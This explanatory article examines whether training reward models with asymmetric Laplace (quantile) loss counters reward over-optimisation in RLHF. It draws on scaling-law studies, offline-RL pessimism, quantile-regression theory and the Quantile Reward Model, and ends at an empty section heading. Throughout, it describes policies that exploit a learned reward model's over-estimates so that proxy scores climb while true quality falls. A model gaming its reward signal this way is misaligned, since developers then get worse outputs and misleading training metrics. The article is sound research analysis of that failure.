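# Asymmetric Laplace (quantile) loss as a source of pessimism in learned reward models

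## What is reward over-optimisation, and what does pessimism mean?

Reward over-optimisation is a failure in language model training in which, past some point, a model's score keeps rising while the quality of its responses stalls or gets worse. The score comes from a second network, the reward model, which is trained on human or AI judgements, and developers adjust the language model to raise it. Pessimism is a family of remedies that score each response by a low plausible value of its true quality instead of the best single estimate. One simple way to obtain low scores would be to train the reward model with a loss that penalises an over-estimate more than an under-estimate of the same size. With the loss derived from an asymmetric Laplace distribution (two exponential tails of unequal length joined at a peak), the reward model predicts a lower quantile of the judgements, a value that only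 a small share of them fall below, whereas an ordinary regression loss would make it predict their mean. Whether such a reward guards against over-optimisation depends on where the reward model makes its errors and how optimisation leads to them.

### From comparisons to a policy

The three steps of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) are supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning (*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). In fine-tuning, a language model learns to follow instructions by imitating written examples. Developers then sample two responses to the same prompt from that model and ask a judge which is better.

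The reward model is a network r(x, y) that returns a single number for a prompt x and a response y. To connect numbers with choices, developers usually adopt a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley–Terry model, the chance that a judge prefers response y₁ to response y₂ is

P(y₁ beats y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

Equal rewards give even odds, a difference of 1 gives 73 per cent, and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the fit by maximum likelihood. If y⁺ is the response the judge chose and y⁻ the one the judge rejected, training minimises the average over all recorded comparisons of

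−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)).

This loss depends only on the margin, the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every response does not change the loss, so the absolute level of a Bradley–Terry reward carries no information.

In the last step the language model becomes the policy π, and the model it started from serves as the reference policy π_ref. Training maximises

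E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where the average runs over prompts and over responses that the policy produces. The KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence measures how far the policy has moved from the reference. It is zero when the two agree, and its unit here is the nat, the natural-logarithm counterpart of the bit. The coefficient β is the price per nat. The penalty exists because the reward model learned from responses of the starting model, and its scores deserve less trust further away.

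For a fixed prompt this problem has an exact solution, which Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, take as their starting point:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over reference responses and makes the probabilities sum to one. Written in terms of π*, the objective equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy, and the second is largest, at zero, when π equals π*, so π* is the optimum. Limiting the divergence to at most K, instead of penalising it with weight β, leads to the same family of policies.

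The exponential magnifies errors in the reward model. Suppose two responses are equally good and equally likely under the reference policy, but the reward model scores one of them 1 point too high. The optimal policy then produces the over-rated response 2.7 times as often as the other at β = 1, and 148 times as often at β = 0.2.

Developers can also use a reward model without training the policy. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from the reference policy and keep the one with the highest proxy reward, the learned score being optimised. The usual formula for the resulting divergence from the reference policy is log N − (N − 1)/N, which is about 0.6 nats for N = 4 and 6 nats for N = 1,000. On a safety task and a summarisation task, Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that best-of-N came close to the highest reward attainable at a given divergence, while three common training algorithms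 (PPO, GRPO and DPO) stayed well below it.

### Why optimisation finds the over-estimates

A reward model can have no overall bias and still score some responses too high and others too low. Its score for a randomly chosen response is right on average, but the highest score is probably too high, because a response reaches the top partly through quality and partly through error in its favour. This overestimate grows on average as selection becomes stronger.

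Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, worked out the simplest case. Call the better measure that stands in for true quality the gold reward, and let the proxy equal the gold reward plus independent noise of mean zero. If both are normally distributed, a response with proxy reward s has expected gold reward

m + (s − m) · V/(V + W),

where m is the mean gold reward, V its variance and W the variance of the noise. With V = W, half of every apparent gain is real. That is disappointing but harmless, since the expected gold reward still rises whenever the proxy does. Noise of this kind cannot make responses worse than they were at the start.

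Optimisation does actual harm only if the reward model's errors are larger among the responses that optimisation reaches last. Monteiro Paes and colleagues proved that, for a given prompt, the gain in gold reward from the optimal policy equals the covariance, across reference responses, between the gold reward and the weight exp(r/β)/Z(x). As β shrinks, that weight concentrates on the few responses with the highest proxy reward, and the gain comes to depend almost entirely on them. If those responses score highly because of the reward model's mistakes, the covariance falls and may turn negative. In their analysis, the gap between optimising the proxy and optimising the gold reward grows exponentially with the size of the reward error and with 1/β.

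### The rise and fall of gold reward

Human judgements cost too much to track quality through a long optimisation run, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, in place of human judges. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team held back a tenth of these comparisons for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised against each proxy, by best-of-N or by reinforcement learning, and tracked how the gold model scored the resulting responses.

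It rose and then fell, while the proxy reward went on climbing. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, they found that these curves fit the gold reward:

- best-of-N: R = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(a − b·log d)

The constants a and b depend on the proxy. For best-of-N, the peak is at d = a/(2b), and at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence, the gain has fallen to zero. The team chose the best-of-N curve using data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed that it predicted the results up to N = 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller b, so their peaks were later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

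Two further findings make divergence harder to use as a safety control. Reinforcement learning used far more divergence than best-of-N for the same amount of optimisation, so a divergence limit tuned on one method does not carry over to the other. Raising the KL penalty β acted like stopping early and did not improve the gold reward at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

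They attribute the decline mainly to responses outside the range of the proxy's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may reward length without limit, and optimisation then produces answers so long that the rule no longer holds. On this account, a remedy must address the proxy's over-estimates on unfamiliar responses.

The same pattern appears in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits these methods when win rates judged by GPT-4 replace the gold reward. Practitioners know the pattern too. In lecture slides on RLHF, Lambert describes runs that look healthy because the training reward keeps climbing, while downstream evaluations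 peak and then decline.

### How much optimisation a dataset can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derived one and tested it with larger models. With M comparisons and a divergence budget of K nats, the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

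√min(log M, K).

Aouad and colleagues model alignment as choosing the best of many possible responses. The gold rewards of these responses are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. A policy that moves at most K nats from the reference can gain at most s√(2K), however good its data. The amount of data also limits the gain. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the comparisons carry no information about any other responses. Since the best of n normal draws lies roughly s√(2 log n) above the mean, the gain cannot exceed s√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). The lower of the two limits applies. Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and proxies that achieve the same order of growth, both with clean labels and with noisy Bradley–Terry labels.

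The budget K should therefore grow like log(pM). A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks over-optimisation. Ten times as many comparisons justify only 2.3 more nats. Best-of-N has a divergence close to log N − 1, so N should grow in proportion to M. Because p is an idealised quantity that a developer cannot determine from a dataset, the rule specifies how the budget should grow but not where it should start.

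The experiment used Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as gold and Qwen3 models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters as proxies. A reference policy generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 training prompts, giving 300 pairs per prompt and up to 300,000 comparisons. The test set had 8,192 responses to each of 128 other prompts. The experiment measured the N at which best-of-N reached its highest gold reward for each proxy, and how that peak grew as M, the number of training comparisons, increased from 600 to 300,000.

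| Proxy and labels | R² of the √log M fit |
|---|---|
| 0.6B, clean | 0.991–0.992 |
| 1.7B, clean | 0.989 |
| 4B, clean | 0.970–0.972 |
| 0.6B and 1.7B, noisy | 0.947–0.963 |

The ranges cover best-of-N and a second method, which reweights the sampled responses by the exponential formula for the optimal policy. For the 0.6B proxy with clean labels and best-of-N, growth in proportion to √M reached only 0.803 and growth in proportion to M only 0.571, so the data rule out fast growth. They distinguish less clearly between √log M and log M, which fit equally well for the smallest proxy. Statistical tests favour √log M for the larger proxies with clean labels. In the noisy condition, where 33.6 per cent of the labels differed from the clean ones, log M fits about as well as √log M.

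These fits describe the height of the peak, which Aouad and colleagues located using the gold model. A developer has no gold model, and the rule for choosing K in advance rests on the derivation. They increased M by adding prompts with 300 comparisons each, from two prompts in the smallest dataset to a thousand in the largest, so the amount of data and its variety grow together. They trained no policy and used no human labels.

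One step in their proof bears directly on pessimism. They construct a proxy that scores each response by its average gold reward given the comparisons, and a response absent from the data gets the overall mean. Any policy's expected reward under this proxy equals its expected gold reward, so a larger budget can never lower the gold reward on average. A trained network has no such guarantee, because it may score an unfamiliar response far above the mean, and nothing in the comparisons corrects it.

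### Pessimism as a lower confidence bound

The technical sense of pessimism comes from offline reinforcement learning, where a learner must choose actions using only a fixed dataset and cannot try anything new. A policy that trains against a frozen reward model is in a similar position. The standard illustration is a row of slot machines, or "arms", with a record of past plays.

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, give an example in which the best arm always gives a reward of ½, while every other arm gives 1 with probability ¼ and 0 otherwise. If the dataset contains many plays of the best arm and a single play of another arm that happened to give 1, that other arm has the highest average reward. More data does not necessarily fix this. They prove that for any dataset size of 500 plays or more, there is a problem in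 which choosing the arm with the highest average loses almost 0.3 in expected reward, even though the best arm accounts for over 90 per cent of plays in expectation.

Their remedy is to choose the arm with the largest lower confidence bound, r̂(a) − b(a), where r̂(a) is the average payout and

b(a) = √( log(2A/δ) / (2N(a)) ).

Here A is the number of arms, N(a) is the number of times arm a appears in the record, and δ is the accepted probability that at least one bound fails. With ten arms and δ = 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 for an arm with a thousand plays and 1.73 for an arm with a single play. The reliable arm then scores 0.45 and the lucky one −0.73, so the reliable arm is correctly chosen.

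The penalty has to vary in this way. If b were the same for every arm, subtracting it would leave the ranking as it was and the lucky arm would still win. What b must do is exceed the likely error of each estimate, and the error of an average over N plays shrinks only like 1/√N, so the bound must sit far below the estimate where data are thin. Suppose it does, and every error |r̂(a) − r(a)| is at most b(a). Write â for the chosen arm and a* for the best one. Then

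r(â) ≥ r̂(â) − b(â) ≥ r̂(a*) − b(a*) ≥ r(a*) − 2b(a*).

The first step holds because the bound is valid, the second because â has the largest bound, and the third because the estimate for a* is off by at most b(a*). The loss therefore depends only on how well the data cover the best arm, not on over-estimates of badly covered arms.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, extended the argument to decisions made over many steps. They require a penalty that, with high probability, exceeds the estimation error for every situation and action at once. They also proved that no method, pessimistic or not, can make up for data that barely cover the best course of action. Steier (2026), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, makes the same point about coverage. A learner with a fixed dataset cannot improve its coverage and can only guard against the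 gaps.

Pessimism can also help when the reward is learned from comparisons. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, constructed a case where a policy based on the plain maximum-likelihood reward keeps an expected loss above 0.1, while the loss of a pessimistic version goes to zero. Pessimism is harder to apply to language models because a standard Bradley–Terry reward model returns one number and no measure of its uncertainty, as Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*. A developer who wants to penalise uncertainty therefore has to build the penalty separately, for instance from the disagreement among several reward models.

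### Three meanings of a conservative reward

A skewed loss could make a reward model pessimistic without that extra machinery. Developers would keep one network with one output and change only the loss, penalising each unit of over-estimate, say, nine times as heavily as a unit of under-estimate. Statisticians call this the pinball loss, and the prediction that minimises its expected value is the one that a tenth of the judgements fall below.

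A conservative reward is lower, but "conservative" could mean several things. Suppose people rate responses to one prompt from 1 to 10. Everyone gives response A a 7. Half the raters give response B a 10 and half a 5, for a mean of 7.5. No rater has ever seen a response like C.

In its weakest sense, pessimism means reporting a lower score. A score of 5 for B is a cautious figure to show a person, since no rater scored it lower. But lowering scores does not by itself change the policy. If every response to a prompt loses the same two points, best-of-N picks the same response and the KL-regularised optimum does not change.

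A reward could also be conservative by ranking risky responses lower. The mean ranks B above A, but the lower quantile reverses the order, so optimisation favours A, the response on which raters agree. The lower quantile penalises judgement spread, the variation in ratings that would remain with unlimited data, so a million more ratings of B would leave its lower quantile at 5.

Pessimism in offline reinforcement learning ranks unfamiliar responses, such as C, lower. The penalty b(a) measures model uncertainty, which comes from limited data and shrinks as data accumulate. If Gao and colleagues are right about where the gold reward is lost, this is the kind of conservatism needed to counter over-optimisation. But the skewed loss is a sum over rated responses, which don't include C. The network extrapolates C's score from A, B and the rest of the training data, and that score may be high.

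## How does an asymmetric Laplace likelihood estimate a quantile?

Suppose people rate a response on a numerical scale, and write z for one rating. The asymmetric Laplace distribution with location μ, scale σ > 0 and quantile level τ between 0 and 1 has the density

f(z) = τ(1 − τ)/σ · exp(−ρ_τ((z − μ)/σ)),

where ρ_τ is the pinball loss:

- ρ_τ(u) = τ·u if u ≥ 0
- ρ_τ(u) = (1 − τ)·|u| if u < 0

Here σ is a distance on the rating scale, not the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry model. When μ is the prediction, u is the rating minus the prediction. The loss grows by τ per unit of under-estimation (positive u) and by 1 − τ per unit of over-estimation (negative u). Its graph is a V with unequal arms, like a check mark, so it is also called "check loss".

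The density has two exponential tails that meet at μ. The average distance from μ is σ/(1 − τ) for ratings in the lower tail and σ/τ for ratings in the upper tail. At τ = 0.1 these are 1.1σ and 10σ, so a small τ goes with a short tail below and a long one above. Integrating the density gives the distribution function, the probability of a rating at or below z:

- F(z) = τ · exp((1 − τ)(z − μ)/σ) for z ≤ μ
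- F(z) = 1 − (1 − τ) · exp(−τ(z − μ)/σ) for z > μ

Both expressions equal τ at z = μ, so the location parameter μ is the τ-quantile of the distribution. Fitting this distribution to human ratings still recovers their τ-quantile, even though the ratings do not follow it.

### From likelihood to quantile

Maximum likelihood picks the μ under which the observed ratings are most probable. For n ratings, the negative log-likelihood is

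n log σ − n log(τ(1 − τ)) + (1/σ) · Σ ρ_τ(zᵢ − μ).

The 1/σ comes outside the sum because the pinball loss is proportional to the size of the error. The first two terms do not contain μ, and 1/σ is positive, so the μ that maximizes the likelihood is the one with the smallest total pinball loss, whatever σ is.

That μ is a quantile of the data. Let F now stand for the distribution function of the actual ratings, which may have any shape with a finite mean. The expected loss of predicting μ is

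L(μ) = τ · ∫_{z>μ} (z − μ) dF(z) + (1 − τ) · ∫_{z<μ} (μ − z) dF(z).

Raise μ by a small amount. Ratings above μ, a share 1 − F(μ) of the total, come closer, which saves τ per unit. The remaining share F(μ) moves further away, which costs 1 − τ per unit. Hence

L′(μ) = (1 − τ)F(μ) − τ(1 − F(μ)) = F(μ) − τ,

and the derivative is zero where F(μ) = τ. Because F never decreases, the expected loss falls until μ reaches the quantile and rises after it, so no other minimum exists elsewhere. Koenker (2017), in *Quantile regression 40 years on*, gives this derivation and covers the awkward case in which F is flat at height τ. Every point on the flat stretch then minimises the loss, and statisticians by convention take the smallest. With whole-number ratings F climbs in steps, and if one of the steps jumps past τ, the minimum is at that step.

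Koenker traces the idea for a single quantity back at least to Francis Edgeworth in 1888. *Regression Quantiles* (Bassett and Koenker, 1978) extended it to regression, where the predicted quantile varies with each case's features.

### Choosing τ from a cost ratio

A developer may find it easier to say how much worse an over-estimate is than to name a quantile. Suppose one unit of over-estimate costs k times as much as one unit of under-estimate. The objective that Rahman and Vossmeyer (2019), in *Estimation and Applications of Quantile Regression for Binary Longitudinal Data*, write out has weight 1 − τ on over-estimates and τ on under-estimates (their own yes-or-no outcomes need further machinery). Setting the ratio of the weights to k gives

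(1 − τ)/τ = k, so τ = 1/(1 + k).

Weighting overestimates and underestimates equally gives the median. Weighting overestimates 3 times as heavily as underestimates gives τ = 0.25, 9 times gives τ = 0.1, and 99 times gives τ = 0.01. Only the ratio of the weights matters, because multiplying both by the same positive number doesn't move the minimum.

The formula gives a quantile level once a developer has chosen the ratio of the harm from over-rating a response to the harm from under-rating it. The harm from over-rating depends on how hard the policy will later optimise against the score. Even if a ratio of 9 suits a score shown to a reader, that is no reason to use it in training.

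### Two responses with ten ratings each

Ten people rate two responses on a scale from 0 to 4. Response A receives ten ratings of 3. Response B receives two ratings of 1 and eight of 4, for a mean of 3.4.

For A, a prediction of 3 has zero loss at every τ. For B, the best prediction depends on τ. At τ = 0.1, a prediction of 4 over-estimates two ratings by 3 points each, for an average loss of 2 × 3 × 0.9 / 10 = 0.54. A prediction of 1 under-estimates eight ratings by 3 points each, but under-estimates are weighted by 0.1 rather than 0.9, so the average loss is 8 × 3 × 0.1 / 10 = 0.24.

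| Prediction for B | Loss at τ = 0.1 | Loss at τ = 0.2 | Loss at τ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.34 | 0.68 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.72 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

At τ = 0.1, B scores 1, well below A. At τ = 0.3, B scores 4, which is above both A and B's mean. A developer who chose τ = 0.3 would penalise over-estimates 2.3 times as heavily as under-estimates and still get a higher score for B than ordinary regression gives.

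So a τ below one half does not guarantee a prediction below the mean. The τ-quantile is at or below the mean exactly when at least a share τ of the ratings is at or below the mean, and for B, 20 per cent of the ratings are. Even τ = 0.1 is sometimes too high. If nineteen raters give a response 4 and one gives it 0, the mean is 3.8 and the 0.1-quantile is 4. A rare but severe complaint lowers the mean slightly without changing the quantile, which is a serious weakness if the complaint concerns a dangerous answer.

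In the τ = 0.2 column, the loss is flat from 1 to 4, so a network trained by gradient descent could settle on any prediction in that range. When a response has few ratings, a small change in τ can therefore move the target by most of the scale.

The quantile also stays the same when ratings above it change, as long as they remain above it. If the eight satisfied raters had given B a 2 instead of a 4, B's score at τ = 0.1 would still be 1.

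### Squaring the errors instead

A developer who wants a prediction that never exceeds the mean can keep the unequal weights and square the errors. The minimiser is then an expectile. Writing (u)⁺ for u when it is positive and 0 otherwise, and setting the derivative to zero, gives

(1 − τ) · E[(μ − z)⁺] = τ · E[(z − μ)⁺].

At τ = ½ the solution is the mean, where the two expectations are equal. For a smaller τ, the left side is larger at the mean, so μ must decrease to restore the balance. An expectile with τ below ½ is therefore below the mean whenever the ratings vary. B's expectile is 1.9 at τ = 0.1 and 2.9 at τ = 0.3, while its quantile jumps from 1 to 4.

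Unlike a quantile, an expectile can't be read as the value with a given share of ratings below it, and it depends on the distances between ratings as well as their order. Koenker notes that applying any increasing transformation to the ratings transforms their quantiles in the same way. If the top mark is relabelled from 4 to 10, B's 0.1-quantile remains 1, but its 0.1-expectile doubles to 3.8 and overtakes A's 3. This is a real argument for the quantile, since nobody knows how much better a 4 is than a 3, but it has to be weighed against the quantile's jumps and its insensitivity to rare disasters.

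### One network, many responses

To train a reward model, developers replace the constant μ with the network's output r(x, y) and minimize the average of ρ_τ(z − r(x, y)) over all rated responses. Each rating pushes the prediction up with strength τ or down with strength 1 − τ, regardless of its distance from the prediction. An extreme rating therefore has no more influence than a closer one on the same side.

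If the network adds a learned constant to its output, about a share τ of the training ratings falls below the predictions at the optimum, because the gradients on that constant cancel. Developers can check this share. Bassett and Koenker built regression quantiles on the linear version of this result. With p coefficients and N of n observations below the fitted line, τ lies between N/n and (N + p)/n, provided that no more than p observations lie exactly on the fit. But the check only covers the average over the dataset. A model could pass it at τ = 0.1 even if no ratings fell below its predictions for half the responses and a fifth did for the other half.

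Developers who fit several quantile levels separately can also run into quantile crossing, where the estimated quantiles come out in the wrong order. For example, the estimated 0.1-quantile may be higher than the estimated 0.3-quantile, which is impossible in a real distribution. In *Asymmetric Laplace distribution regression model for fitting heterogeneous longitudinal response*, Barbieri, Alcaraz and colleagues (2025) attribute this to fitting each quantile independently.

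Suppose the only feature is response length, w, in hundreds of words, and the training responses run up to 400 words. Suppose also that the fitted 0.1-quantile is 1 + 0.5w and the fitted 0.3-quantile is 2 + 0.3w. The 0.1-quantile is below the 0.3-quantile throughout the training data, but the two lines meet at 500 words. At 600 words, the predicted 0.1-quantile is 4.0, which is higher than the predicted 0.3-quantile of 3.8.

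Barbieri and colleagues describe one remedy for crossing, which is to estimate the quantiles jointly with a constraint that keeps them in order. A developer who trains only the 0.1-quantile will never see a crossing, but the extrapolation error that causes it can still be present. That error may also make the supposedly pessimistic 0.1-quantile model score a response higher than a separately trained mean model does.

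### What a learned scale measures

The pinball loss is enough for a developer who only wants the quantile. The likelihood adds a scale σ, which the developer can fix or learn. For a given μ, the average negative log-likelihood is log σ + L(μ)/σ plus a constant, where L(μ) is the expected pinball loss. Its derivative with respect to σ is 1/σ − L(μ)/σ², which is zero at σ = L(μ), so the learned scale equals the expected pinball loss.

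Giri and Zheng (2026), in *Expected Shortfall under the Asymmetric Laplace Working Likelihood in Bayesian Quantile Regression*, use a known identity that makes this number easier to interpret. At the minimum,

σ = τ · (mean − lower-tail mean),

where the lower-tail mean is the average of the lowest share τ of the outcomes. For B at τ = 0.1, that is 0.1 × (3.4 − 1) = 0.24, which matches the table. The scale thus tells how far the worst ratings fall below the average one. It measures judgement spread, so it cannot serve as a penalty for unfamiliar responses.

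The fitted distribution can be wrong elsewhere even when its location estimates the quantile accurately. Giri and Zheng fitted the density to ten years of daily returns on SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 share index, at τ = 0.05. The estimated quantile was −1.735 per cent, close to the −1.744 per cent in the data, but the fit implied a lower-tail mean of −1.89 per cent, against −2.81 per cent in the data. In simulations, their 95 per cent intervals for the lower-tail mean contained the true value 95.9 per cent of the time when the data were asymmetric Laplace, and 0.0 per cent of the time when the data were normal, Student-t or resampled from the actual returns. A single scale parameter sets the length of both tails. For SPY, 65 per cent of the estimated scale came from returns above the quantile, which carry no information about the size of the losses below it.

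The same thing happens with B at τ = 0.3. The lowest 30 per cent of its ratings are two 1s and a 4, which average 2, but the fitted density implies a lower-tail mean of μ − σ/(1 − τ) = 4 − 0.42/0.7 = 3.4. A developer who needs the lower-tail mean can instead learn the ordinary mean separately and subtract σ/τ, which gives the correct value of 3.4 − 1.4 = 2.

If the network predicts a separate σ for each response, the loss on each response is divided by its own σ, so responses on which raters agree count more in training. Raters agree completely on A, so its expected loss is zero and the likelihood grows without limit as σ shrinks. The same happens on every response if the network memorises one rating for each, so the developer has to set a minimum σ.

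Some models learn the asymmetry as well. *Learning Survival Distributions with the Asymmetric Laplace Distribution* describes a neural network that outputs location, scale and an asymmetry parameter κ, which corresponds to the quantile level τ = κ²/(1 + κ²). Barbieri and colleagues do the same with medical data. When τ is learned, the location is the peak of the fitted distribution, not a quantile the developer chose. For a level p at or below the learned τ, the developer can still compute the quantile as μ + (σ/(1 − τ)) · log(p/τ). Quantiles computed this way never cross, but their accuracy depends on how well the assumed shape fits the ratings, and the guarantee that held for any distribution of ratings no longer applies.

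### A likelihood nobody believes

Statisticians call the asymmetric Laplace density a "working" likelihood, meaning one they compute with but do not take as a description of the data. It would be a poor description, because its shape depends on which quantile the analyst wants to estimate. *Valid standard errors for Bayesian quantile regression with clustered and independent data* (2024) points out that the density is right-skewed for τ below one half and left-skewed above it. Its peak is also fixed at the chosen quantile, so at τ = 0.1 the most common rating of B would have to be its lowest, but it is 4.

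In Bayesian statistics, a likelihood turns a prior distribution over the unknown quantile into a posterior, which shows how uncertain the estimate still is. *Bayesian quantile regression* (Yu and Moyeed, 2001) proposed using the asymmetric Laplace likelihood for this purpose, whatever distribution the data came from. *Posterior Consistency of Bayesian Quantile Regression* (Sriram, Ramamoorthi and Ghosh, 2013) showed that, under conditions that many distributions satisfy, the posterior concentrates on the true quantile as data accumulate, even when the data don't follow an asymmetric Laplace distribution.

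Other densities do not share this property. In simulations by Sriram and colleagues, it failed for a normal likelihood. If a normal density is shifted so that its 0.1-quantile is at μ, the maximum likelihood estimate of μ is the mean minus 1.28 standard deviations. For B, this gives 1.9, but the true 0.1-quantile is 1. Han, Kobayashi and Sugasawa (2026) prove a subtler case in *Robust Bayesian Quantile Regression*. They mix asymmetric Laplace densities of many scales to resist outliers. Every density in the mixture has its τ-quantile at μ, and so does the mixture, yet for some smooth error distributions the estimate converges to a value other than the true quantile. Placing a density's τ-quantile at μ is therefore not enough to estimate the quantile. The asymmetric Laplace likelihood does so because maximizing it minimizes the pinball loss.

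Its centre may be right, but the width of the posterior is another matter. Let g be the density of the actual ratings at the quantile, and treat the scale as continuous. With many ratings and a fixed σ, the posterior variance of a single quantile is about σ/(n·g), whereas the estimate really varies from sample to sample with variance τ(1 − τ)/(n·g²). An analyst who quadruples σ doubles the width of the interval without seeing any new data. Yang, Wang and He (2016), in *Posterior Inference in Bayesian Quantile Regression with Asymmetric Laplace Likelihood*, derived a correction. For one quantile, it replaces the posterior variance v with

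n · τ(1 − τ) · v² / σ².

Substituting σ/(n·g) for v gives the correct variance. The scale cancels, and the analyst never has to estimate g.

In simulations by Yang and colleagues with 200 observations, heavy-tailed errors and τ = 0.1, 90 per cent intervals covered the true value 83 to 85 per cent of the time before the correction and 91 to 92 per cent after it. When all negative values were recorded as zero, coverage was as low as 58 per cent before the correction and 86 per cent after it. An earlier analysis of survey data on women's working hours had set σ to 1, whereas their estimate was 429, and the intervals at σ = 1 were far too narrow.

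Statisticians disagree about whether to learn σ. Yang and colleagues prefer to fix it at a value estimated from the data, since their correction removes its influence in large samples. Santos and Bolfarine (2016), in *On Bayesian quantile regression and outliers*, argue for learning it, because a learned scale adapts to the data and to the chosen quantile. This can improve the fit, but it does not correct the intervals. The two variances agree only when σ = τ(1 − τ)/g, which a learned scale satisfies for asymmetric Laplace data but generally not for other data. For normal data at τ = 0.1, the learned scale makes the posterior variance about a third of what it should be, and a nominal 90 per cent interval covers the true quantile only about 66 per cent of the time. *Calibrated Bayesian Nonparametric Tolerance Intervals* (2026) treats 1/σ as a learning rate, the weight of the data against the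 prior, and calibrates it to give the right coverage.

Most reward-model training produces one set of weights and no posterior, so a fixed σ affects the scores only by changing the weight of the loss relative to weight decay or a similar penalty. The posterior's width matters if a developer wants to subtract an error bar from the predicted quantile. Unlike the quantile itself, that error bar would shrink as ratings accumulate, as a penalty for model uncertainty should. Without a correction, its size would depend on the σ that the developer happened to choose.

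## What happens when the loss is trained on scalar ratings?

The pinball loss applies directly to ratings. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) uses it to build the Quantile Reward Model (QRM), which predicts nineteen quantiles instead of one to capture the whole distribution of judgements. If some users find a response excellent and others find it poor, a model that predicts the mean gives it a middling score that may match nobody's view.

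### The Quantile Reward Model

Dorka started from a Llama-3 model with 8 billion parameters that other researchers had trained as a Bradley–Terry reward model. Its weights stayed frozen, and it only turned each prompt and response into a list of numbers, or features, which Dorka could compute once and reuse.

The first stage fits linear functions of these features with the pinball loss. The targets are ratings of 19 attributes, such as helpfulness, truthfulness, code style and safety, from eight datasets, all rescaled to between 0 and 1. Each attribute has a separate regression for each of 19 quantile levels, from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, which makes 361 regressions. Dorka used at most 60,000 ratings per attribute.

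The second stage combines the attributes. A small "gating" network sees only the prompt and outputs a weight g_m for each attribute m, with the weights summing to one. If Q_m(τ) is the predicted τ-quantile of attribute m, the combined quantile is

Q(τ) = Σ g_m · Q_m(τ).

Dorka trained the gating network on preference pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss, using the average of the combined distribution as the reward. The regressions did not change at this stage, so QRM's information about spread comes entirely from ratings. (Other methods learn a distribution from comparisons alone.)

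On RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model gives the better of two responses the higher score, QRM scored 91.2. The most informative comparison is with ArmoRM, a similar reward model that predicts the mean of each attribute by least squares and scored 90.8. QRM was 1.7 points ahead on difficult chat prompts and 1.1 points behind on safety. Dorka suspects, perhaps rightly, that quantile regression handles conflicting annotations better. But the benchmark used the average of QRM's distribution, so the result doesn't measure the quality of the lower quantiles.

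Later results cast doubt on even this small advantage. On the October 2024 leaderboard that the developer Skywork reproduces, a newer 8-billion-parameter QRM scored 93.1, the same as Skywork's own scalar model of that size. *Diffusion Reward Models* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) compares reward models on five newer benchmarks, where an 8-billion-parameter QRM averaged 64.1 and ArmoRM 62.3. The paper treats the two as having the same backbone (the underlying pretrained network), but Dorka names Skywork's scalar model as the backbone of the newer QRM. That model averaged 64.8 in the same tests, so the quantile layers did not raise the average score of the network they were built on.

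### A reinforcement learning run without a gold reward

Dorka also trained two policies against QRM, starting from Llama-3 8B and using HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. One policy received the mean of QRM's distribution as its reward. The other received

E[−exp(−λr)],

where the average runs over QRM's quantile estimates and a larger λ puts more emphasis on low values. By the end of training, the second policy had higher estimated quantiles at the levels from 0.05 to 0.25, and its mean was similar. Dorka concludes that it produces fewer very poor responses.

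The run cannot support that conclusion, because QRM both supplied the reward and measured the outcome. A policy that had learned to exploit QRM's errors would have produced the same rising curves. Dorka reports no gold reward or human evaluation, and did not vary the strength of optimisation to look for a peak.

The exponential would have changed the training even if QRM had predicted no spread, because its slope flattens as r rises. At λ = 5, improving a response from 0.1 to 0.2 raises the transformed reward 33 times as much as improving one from 0.8 to 0.9. Training a policy on an ordinary scalar reward, transformed in the same way, would therefore also concentrate on improving its worst responses. Dorka did not run this control, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement in the lower tail came from the quantiles.

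Dorka's policy maximised an exponential utility, a standard way to express aversion to risk, which uses all nineteen quantile levels. Hahami and colleagues describe Dorka as optimising QRM's lower quantiles, but the experiment did not test that objective. For example, if response B's eight ratings of 4 dropped to 2, its 0.1-quantile would stay the same, but its exponential utility would fall at every λ.

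### Adding up the attributes

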